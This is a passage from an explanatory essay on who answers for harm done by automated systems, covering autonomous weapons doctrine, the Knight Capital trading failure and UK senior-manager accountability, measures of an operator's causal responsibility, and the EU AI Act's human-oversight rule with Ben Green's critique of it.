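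Soldiers also differ from autonomous weapons in how they can be trained and punished. An army can teach a soldier general rules and rely on his common sense to apply them in situations nobody foresaw. If that isn't enough, the threat of punishment may restrain him. A commander can have a weapon reprogrammed or switched off, but Spadaro does not regard either as punishment. She also argues that a superior who can never punish a weapon, or hand it over to a court, cannot have effective control over it. This last claim is less secure, because the court decision she relies on defines effective control as the ability to prevent, repress or report crimes. A commander who can prevent a weapon's attacks might meet the first of these conditions.

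Spadaro's argument about the crime is harder to answer. A superior is responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which a machine lacks. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the unlawful act should be enough, since a commander can sometimes be responsible for the act of a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the intent that the crime requires. Dropping the requirement of intent would mean convicting a commander for something close to negligence whenever her weapon malfunctioned.

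Spadaro's argument also applies to the people who operate the weapon. If a drone's autonomy keeps its operator from forming the intent needed for a war crime, the operator has committed no crime, so his superior can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. Spadaro would solve this at the operator's level, by making sure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

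Commanders must still supervise the people around the weapon. Spadaro uses the case law on preventing crimes to derive duties to train operators in how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to switch it off. A commander should understand the weapon well enough to judge whether her forces can use it lawfully in the circumstances. She can limit where and for how long it operates, and should get reports on its attacks.

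These duties become stricter after a failure. The first time a weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, the operator may lack the intent required for a war crime. After that, the operator and his superior both know the weapon can do this. If the superior lets him keep using it and further crimes follow, she may be guilty. To avoid this, she might have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have fixed it.

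Mistakenly shooting down an ally is not normally a war crime, so the doctrine did not cover the Patriot cases, but its reasoning about warnings still applies to them morally. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders knew the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and they responded by putting the launchers on standby. This precaution was real but depended on every officer remembering that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. The commanders had eleven days to notice this and make sure everyone knew it.

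Spadaro's objection is a serious but limited problem for the supervisor model. It counts against equating a commander's relation to a weapon with her relation to a soldier, and it supports Köhler's view that the weapon is an instrument. But a commander can still owe an explanation for a death that is nobody's crime. Comparing the weapon to a subordinate also has a practical danger. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. Officers who think this way may be more willing to blame the machine.

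### Signing for the machine in advance

If no one clearly deserves blame for what an autonomous weapon does, an army could ask someone to accept the blame beforehand. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing, such as a general or a minister, would agree to be responsible for whatever the weapon did, even if the agreement were her only connection to a particular killing. In return, she would have the prestige of the office.

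Holding a general answerable for every mistake an autonomous weapon makes has some precedent in ministers who resign over failures they knew nothing about. Bereaved families would know who was answerable, and the general would have a reason to read the test results before signing off on the weapon.

But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it. If an innocent woman volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence, a court that accepts her offer punishes the wrong person. A general who had done everything possible to prevent an unlawful killing would be in much the same position, and punishing her would hide Danaher's retribution gap without closing it. Families might also come to see the signature as a ritual and the penalty as an accepted risk of the job.

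The proposal works better for duties than for blame. People can take on a duty to explain, apologise and compensate by promising to, as Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby suggested for hospitals. But the general's promise would be worth little unless she had access to the weapon's records and the power to withdraw it from use. With those powers she would be managing the weapon, so she would already be answerable under the supervisor model, and her signature would mainly serve to record who she is.

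### Responsible together

Seumas Miller, a philosopher who has written widely on police and military killing, holds that the people who make an attack possible share responsibility for it. He understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which belongs to the members of a group rather than to the group itself. Each member is responsible for the outcome together with the others, because each does her part towards an end they share. An army's attack involves layers of such cooperation, as some people gather intelligence, others plan, and others load and fire. Designers and commanders who knowingly put an autonomous weapon to work can be jointly responsible for the people it kills, even if none of them selected a victim.

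This approach fits Hawley's history of Patriot better than a search for one culpable officer does. The software engineers, the trainers and the commanders each did something without which the crew would probably not have fired on the Tornado. The approach also avoids de Jong's worry that the shares of blame are too small.

The main objection to Miller's account is that it may hold too many people responsible too easily. The engineer who adapted Safeguard's logic for Patriot shared with the crew in Kuwait only the broad aim of defending against attack. He could not have known that the Army would cut its training in the 1990s or send a battery to war without its communications equipment. Nobody shared the aim of destroying a Tornado. To hold the engineer responsible for that, Miller would have to show that the engineer should have foreseen such an accident and done more to prevent it, and would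 have to show the same for each other person separately.

If it cannot be shown, the engineer may have helped to cause the deaths without deserving any blame. When it can be shown for several people, the family still needs to know whom to ask first. Joint responsibility doesn't determine this, so an army would have to assign one officer to collect everyone's explanations.

### What governments have agreed

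Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another is that such weapons should be kept "within a responsible chain of command and control", as Spadaro quotes it. A third is that the weapons should not be treated as if they were human.

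The principles rule out blaming the weapon, but they do not specify which human should be responsible or how much control that person needs. Spadaro found that states broadly agreed on keeping autonomous weapons within a human chain of command, but not on what level or form of control that requires. In 2023 states asked their group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty, and to report to a review conference in 2026.

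American experience suggests that much depends on those details. Hawley writes that US air-defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He found that, in practice, developers and users considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The officer who readied the launchers near Karbala would have met that standard.

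If governments take the reference to a weapon's life cycle seriously, more people would be answerable. For Patriot, they would include the engineers who reused Safeguard's logic, the testers who found the misclassifications, and whoever should have passed their findings on to the crews. A treaty could require an army to record who approved each mode of operation, on what evidence and for what conditions. An investigator would then know whom to question after a shootdown, and an officer approving an automatic mode would know that he or she could be questioned.

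## Knight Capital and the managers of trading software

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, made roughly 1,500 unwanted trades a second for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but nobody at Knight could have approved or vetoed the trades one at a time. Anyone who answers for those trades therefore has to answer mainly for earlier decisions about how to install the software, what limits to put on it and who could switch it off.

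### Old code on the eighth server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, often as several smaller orders. If a customer wanted 5,000 shares, SMARS might send out fifty orders for 100 each.

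On 1 August, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken the stopping mechanism, so if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer had all the shares she wanted.

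From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg.

Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half in which they might have caught this. From 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

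After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Because of the error, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

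Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a rival, Getco, helped bail the firm out and then merged with it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Watching the trades and watching the router

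A person who spent one second on each of the 4 million trades would need 46 days without a break. She would also have found little wrong, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The error showed up only when someone compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had gone in. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

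When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, which SMARS would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Several systems fed the account, so staff could not quickly tell which one was making the trades and had to be stopped.

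The technology team then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because orders reaching those servers now switched on Power Peg too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so disconnecting SMARS after five minutes might have saved most of the money.

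Knight's staff were therefore out of the loop for each trade but on the loop for the program as a whole. Matthias was right that people cannot control a machine this fast in real time, if control means judging each of its actions. But staff could disconnect SMARS without understanding it, as long as they had an alarm and clear authority to act on it, which Knight's managers had had years to provide.

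### What the rules require beforehand

Knight was already bound by the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. The SEC (2013) announced the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in the MiFID II directive and a regulation that supplements it, have applied since January 2018. They do not cover software that only chooses which exchange an order goes to, but they would probably have covered SMARS because it also split orders up.

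| Duty | US market access rule | EU rules | What it could have done at Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check limits before each order | Block orders that would exceed preset capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated | Block orders outside price and size limits, and switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions | Stopped SMARS within seconds, if the limits covered its total trading |
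| Test software | Not listed separately, but the SEC read it into the general duty to manage risk | Test before first use and before any substantial update, and have a designated person authorise the release | Revealed in 2005 that Power Peg no longer knew when to stop |
| Have a kill function | Not listed separately, but the SEC held that Knight needed guidance on when to disconnect | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Cut the loss, if staff had also disconnected SMARS so that it sent no more orders |
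| Monitor in real time | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Raise alerts within five seconds | Warned staff when the account held perhaps $12 million and not billions |
| Review every year | Review the controls, and have the chief executive certify that they comply | Assess and validate systems and controls, with senior management's approval | Shown that nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |

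These duties differ in how much they depend on a person's reaction. An automatic limit works whatever the cause of the error, even if no one is watching. It has to apply to the total, because a limit on each order's size would have let through nearly every 100-share trade. Alerts and kill functions depend on how the person who receives the alert responds, and Knight's senior staff were already looking at the account that had grown so large. Testing would not have caught the technician's mistake, since the new code worked wherever he or she had installed it. Catching that mistake required a second person to check all eight servers, which the SEC thought could have prevented the incident.

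Knight did carry out annual reviews, but its initial assessment largely consisted of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

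In March 2012, the chief executive signed that year's certificate. Because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation, though the right wording would not have changed what happened on 1 August. The chief executive believed the controls were adequate, and eight senior employees had signed statements saying so, but a certificate protects the public only if the signer first finds out whether it is true.

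The technician deserves little of the blame. Missing one of eight servers is an ordinary mistake, and managers who let one person install trading software unchecked should expect it. But the SEC's order sanctioned only the firm. It called the violations "willful", which in this branch of law means that someone knew what they were doing, even if they didn't know it broke a rule. The order therefore settled Knight's liability but not which of its managers, if any, deserved blame.

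### A named manager and her reasonable steps

British law tries to prevent this kind of uncertainty about who in a firm is responsible. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. This led to the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The people in a firm's most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of her responsibilities.

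Suppose Knight had been a London bank, and Priya's statement put her in charge of its trading systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, could hold her liable for the firm's failure only by proving that:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. Priya was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so.
3. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

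Under an earlier version of the law, Priya would have had to prove that she took reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. The FCA would judge her by what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight. She would have to explain why nobody double-checked new software, why the $2 million limit was not connected to anything, and why staff had no instructions for disconnecting SMARS. She would not need to justify any of the 4 million trades or to have known about the eighth server. If she had ordered a second check and sampled the records, and a technician had falsified them, she would have a good defence.

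The nearest real case is the British bank TSB's failed computer migration. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly managed the supplier that built and ran the platform, including checking whether the supplier was ready. The regulator did not hold him responsible for each locked account. No machine had made a decision, so the case is only a partial precedent for AI, but it shows that a regulator can fine a manager for accepting assurances too easily.

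### From trading software to AI

The FCA has chosen to apply the existing regime to AI without writing special rules. According to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*, a senior manager at a larger firm who is accountable for a business area is also responsible for the AI used in it, while the heads of operations and risk are responsible for technology in general. Some of the difficulty that de Jong found in Nyholm's five questions remains. If a bank's AI turns down loan applicants for bad reasons, the heads of lending, operations and risk may each be partly responsible, though the written statements at least give an investigator a list of people to start with.

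In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI, and how they are accountable when it does harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reports that the FCA's David Geale told the committee that individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Taken literally, that is too broad, because a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable.

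Some in the industry objected that managers would have to answer for systems they do not fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding. How much they need to understand depends on the control. A cap on a trading program's total position works even if the person who set it doesn't know why the program might go wrong. But nobody can put a similar cap on bad advice. If a bank's chatbot steers anxious customers into unsuitable pensions, the harm may not show up in any figure for years, and a manager who doesn't understand how the chatbot tends to fail won't know what to look for.

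A review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, published in July 2026, found a similar limit. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), people generally consider the regime robust where AI supports human decisions. Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that the regime comes under strain when humans merely approve or observe what the AI does, because the firm then struggles to show that anyone had meaningful control. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that the review left open what reasonable steps would be in that case. The law firm HSF Kramer advises firms to check a system before they use it and to keep monitoring its results for signs of decline. That is sensible advice for software that changes with new data, and Knight's experience with Power Peg suggests that it applies to old code too.

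The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI on 19 October. Governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. A month later the FCA added that a firm and its senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

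Managers probably won't know where the line is until a case is decided, and FD Capital had found no decided cases involving AI by mid-2026. One may follow, since lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement after the FCA found problems at more than 200 firms.

The government is loosening the regime. A bill introduced in 2026 would remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute and let firms notify regulators of some appointments without first getting approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The regulators could keep many of these requirements in their own rules. For AI, losing the statements would matter more than losing prior approval, because after harm was done an investigator would again have to work out who had been in charge.

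### Answering for the controls

Priya answers for the controls on the trading software, not for each trade. This fits the wording of the supervisor model better than it fits Nyholm's argument for the model, because his traveller and bank robber are both ready to step in if something goes wrong. Nobody could have stepped in between one of Knight's trades and the next. Priya is answerable because she could limit what the software was able to do, much as Himmelreich's commander controls a risk without choosing the target.

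This keeps the model's conclusion but replaces part of the argument for it. The new argument resembles Köhler's in one respect, since most of the duties of his dog breeders and handlers also come before anything goes wrong. But Priya's duties are more like those of a manager running a team, because she may never touch SMARS and much of what she has to arrange concerns people: who checks the technician's work, who reads the error emails, and who may disconnect the system without asking. Nyholm compared the machine to a member of the team, but at Knight the comparison with management works best for the human staff around the machine.

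A critic could object that a manager who answers only for controls can easily avoid talking about the harm. An investor who sold her savings at a price Knight had distorted wants to know about that sale, and a description of Knight's risk framework would not explain it. Priya has to explain how Knight's controls affected the sale. She can tell the investor that the price fell because SMARS kept selling after its customers' orders were complete, and that it kept selling because nobody had set up a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. She could not have explained this at 9:31 that morning, but she can find it out afterwards, and it is her job to do so.

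Managers may also collect evidence of reasonable steps instead of taking them. Knight had an inventory of controls, written procedures for reviewing them and a signed certificate. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking what a control did when someone tried to break it. For instance, a bank could send many duplicate orders through a test copy of its router once a quarter and record how many got through before the limit stopped them.

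Suppose Priya had done all this. Her staff checked every server, the limits covered total trading, and an outside team had tried and failed to get past them. Then two faults occurred together for the first time, and the router sent bad orders for three seconds before it shut down. The orders cost the firm $8 million and briefly pushed down the price of a small company's shares. A retired teacher happened to sell hers at that moment for $900 less than they were worth. Priya owes an explanation, and the one she gives clears her. The firm bears its own loss and can be made to compensate the teacher if the law provides for it. Nobody deserves blame, although a human trader who had carelessly sent the same orders would.

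By the usual definition that is a responsibility gap, and reasonable steps do not close it. The gap is fairly easy to accept here because money can compensate for nearly all of the harm, and few people would want someone punished over $900. The same arrangement would leave more of the harm unanswered for if someone had died in those three seconds. Priya must also decide, before she sets any controls, whether to run the software at all. If no limit could keep a fault from ruining the firm's customers before anyone could stop it, switching the software on would not be a reasonable step, however carefully she had done everything else.

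## Overseers who change little: a dairy control room and the EU's oversight rule

Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, the control-room operator in an Israeli cheese factory has the time and authority to overrule any single alert, but he almost never has a good enough reason to, so he does best if he acts on all of them. The European Union's AI Act relies on people in similar positions, because it requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk.

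### The human's share of the outcome

Engineers can calculate how much such a person adds, at least in simple cases. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from how uncertain the outcome is. They then ask how much of that uncertainty remains once we know everything the automation measured, inferred and selected. The remaining fraction is the human's causal responsibility:

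share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, Y is the automation's part, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and an operator shuts a valve half the time. If we don't know whether the alarm is sounding, her action is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose also that she does what the alarm indicates 80% of the time, whether it is sounding or silent. Once we know the alarm's state, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits, so her share is 72%.

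| How often she follows the alarm | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imagined weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the operator's share falls below 20%. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

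Because the share is an average over many occasions, it is more useful for comparing designs than for judging one accident. The calculation also leaves out time, so an operator who must approve each shot can get the same score as one who can only veto it. That difference matters a great deal when the operator has only a minute to decide.

### Why the dairy operator should always obey

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to the cheese factory, which has 30 large milk containers. When a container runs out, a sensor triggers an alert, and the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and triggers the alert while the container still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later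 the production line starts producing a green product. If he doubts the alert, he can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes.

On the factory's figures, the sensors produce about 3,900 true alerts in a working month and one false one. The operators estimate that they can tell from memory whether a container is empty nine times out of ten. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator believes the container is full. False alerts are so rare that there is still a 99.8% chance it is empty. The average costs of his two options are:

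- **Press the button:** about 11 shekels, from a 0.2% chance of ruining milk and detergent worth 5,040 shekels.
- **Go and look:** about 748 shekels, from a 99.8% chance of delaying production for nothing, at a cost of 750 shekels.

He should press the button even when he suspects the alert is false. Checking would be worthwhile only if his memory failed less than once in about 580 times. An operator who follows this policy does whatever the sensor indicates, so his share is zero.

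Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

| Incident | Loss in shekels | The control-room operator's view | The others' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| He obeys a false alert about a container filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | Little responsibility | The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief hold him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agrees |
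| He obeys a false alert about a container filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | Little responsibility | The same three hold him partly responsible, and the production worker fully |
| He doubts a true alert and goes to check | 750 | He acted correctly | Most think he acted correctly, but all except the quality manager still hold him responsible for the delay |

Most of the operator's colleagues held him responsible both for obeying and for checking, so he could hardly avoid blame. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. They call the answers anecdotal because there was only one respondent for each job.

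The shift supervisor had a better argument than this comparison suggests. He had filled the container himself in the first incident, and a container usually lasts four hours. The calculation includes only two choices for the operator, but the supervisor pointed out that the operator could also have called him to ask. The control room gets about 72 of these alerts in a 12-hour shift, though, and the operator could not call about each one. Showing on the screen when each container was last filled would be more practical. The factory's managers, who knew that a sensor failed about once a month, were better placed than the operator to ask for such a display.

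### When people take a larger share than they should

A zero share assumes that the operator behaves perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment on how people actually behave, in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged from the height of rectangles on a screen whether each one represented an intact or a defective item. A red or green signal showed an automatic classifier's conclusion. For half the students, the heights of intact and defective items overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with two classifiers, an accurate one that caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items, and a poor one that caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%.

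| Student's task | Classifier | Best share in theory | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

A larger human share can mean worse decisions. The students with the hard task and the accurate classifier should have left nearly everything to the classifier. Because they overestimated their own ability, they took almost four times the ideal share and did worse than the classifier would have done alone. In a second experiment, another 30 students in the same position took a share of 43%.

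Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, one doing it and the other watching. On a seven-point scale, the students doing the task rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor classifier and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. The classifier's accuracy affected the observers' ratings less, but the observers did not assign more responsibility overall. In the 2019 experiment, too, students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own, although the dairy paper cites that experiment as evidence of a bias against others. The bias at the dairy may have come more from the spoiled milk, or from the respondents' jobs, than from a general habit of blaming operators.

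### How responsible overseers feel

Lawmakers often want a human overseer so that someone will take responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the design of the job affects this. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that flew itself until it met a problem, such as bad weather. They then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For three of the four groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It always left the right action available when there was one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

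People with a single action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. They did not compensate by holding the drone's developer more responsible. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI in hiring, describes a related effect called diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with a colleague or a machine feel less responsible for it.

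On the last flight, a participant with six actions had no more power to save the drone than a participant with one. If the participant with six felt more responsible for that crash, the feeling came from having options rather than from being able to prevent it, though she may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that she could have prevented. Either way, an employer could make an overseer feel responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Their participants technically always had a pseudo-choice, because they could reject every action, but doing so could not have resolved the situation, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

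The experiment also raises doubt about whether the human was needed. Only the group with a single action made significantly better decisions than the others, and its members' only choice was whether to follow the AI.

### Influence is not desert

Douer and Meyer's share measures how unpredictable a person's actions are to someone who knows what the machine did. It does not measure whether those actions were any good. Four operators who work with the alarm from the first example show the difference:

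| What the operator does | Her share | How we would judge her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alarm and tosses a coin | 100% | Reckless |
| Always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates | 0% | Reckless, and the cause of nearly every accident if the alarm is reliable |
| Departs from the alarm once in 10,000 occasions and prevents an explosion each time | Less than 0.2% | Indispensable |
| Always obeys, even when she can see that the alarm is wrong | 0% | Blameworthy on those occasions |

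The second operator reverses every recommendation, yet her share is zero, so the share can fail even as a measure of influence. The third is the kind of overseer that safety rules are meant to provide. Her share is tiny because the measure doesn't include how much is at stake when she steps in.

Blame depends more on what a person was supposed to do. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people stories about humans and machines in driving, medicine and war, and found that people assigned blame for violating norms, whether the violator was a human or a machine. Public opinion could be mistaken, but here it agrees with the supervisor model. The dairy operator who flushed a full container has to explain why he pressed the button. He is cleared if he can say that such alerts are almost never false and that he had no particular reason to doubt this one. If he had just watched a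 colleague fill the container, he would be to blame, even though his average share would still be close to zero.

A low share does matter to the people who designed the job. They should not call the operator a safeguard against the machine's errors if he can do no better than repeat them.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's high-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

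1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must either build in the necessary measures where feasible or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the law). The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions,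 monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. Neither article places a duty on the overseer herself.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

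None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them days before most would have taken effect in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

The dairy's alert system would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but its operator has nearly all the abilities on the list. He knows how the sensor fails, can interpret the alert, and can decline to act on it. An overseer can therefore satisfy the list and still change nothing. The second item on the list might even have made the students with the hard task do worse, since they relied on the classifier too little.

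### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that rules like this do too little good and also cause harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, including the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress that a human must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

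Green finds that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. Some defer too much, as when London police testing live facial recognition believed the computer's matches about three times as often as they should have. Others make decisions worse by overruling the machine. American judges often reject a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same score. Explaining a recommendation may not help either, since experiments have found that it can make people trust a wrong answer more.

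Green's second criticism is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it must never change a sentence, and if it may, the court needed to know whether it was good enough.

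Oversight rules can also shift blame to the overseer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". Yet he also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

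Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers. That may be right, but the officers were not in the dairy operator's position. Their machine was usually wrong, so they had good reason to check it, and they had time to look for other evidence. They are to blame for the arrest, much as the lawyers in Alabama were for their citations. The chief still has to explain why he gave them such a system and why he thought they would catch its mistakes.

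Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. He would reject some systems altogether, even with a human in charge.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Some evidence counts against Green's argument, including a study he cites of a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Algorithms can also predict more accurately and consistently than officials do, so we need to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, rather than only show that overseers make mistakes.

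The more recent comparisons are discouraging. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite research from 2021 to 2025 in which overseers missed wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and sometimes added errors of their own. One work they cite, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The students with the hard task fit this pattern. The pattern is a problem for oversight rules because organisations often adopt AI where they expect it to outperform their staff.

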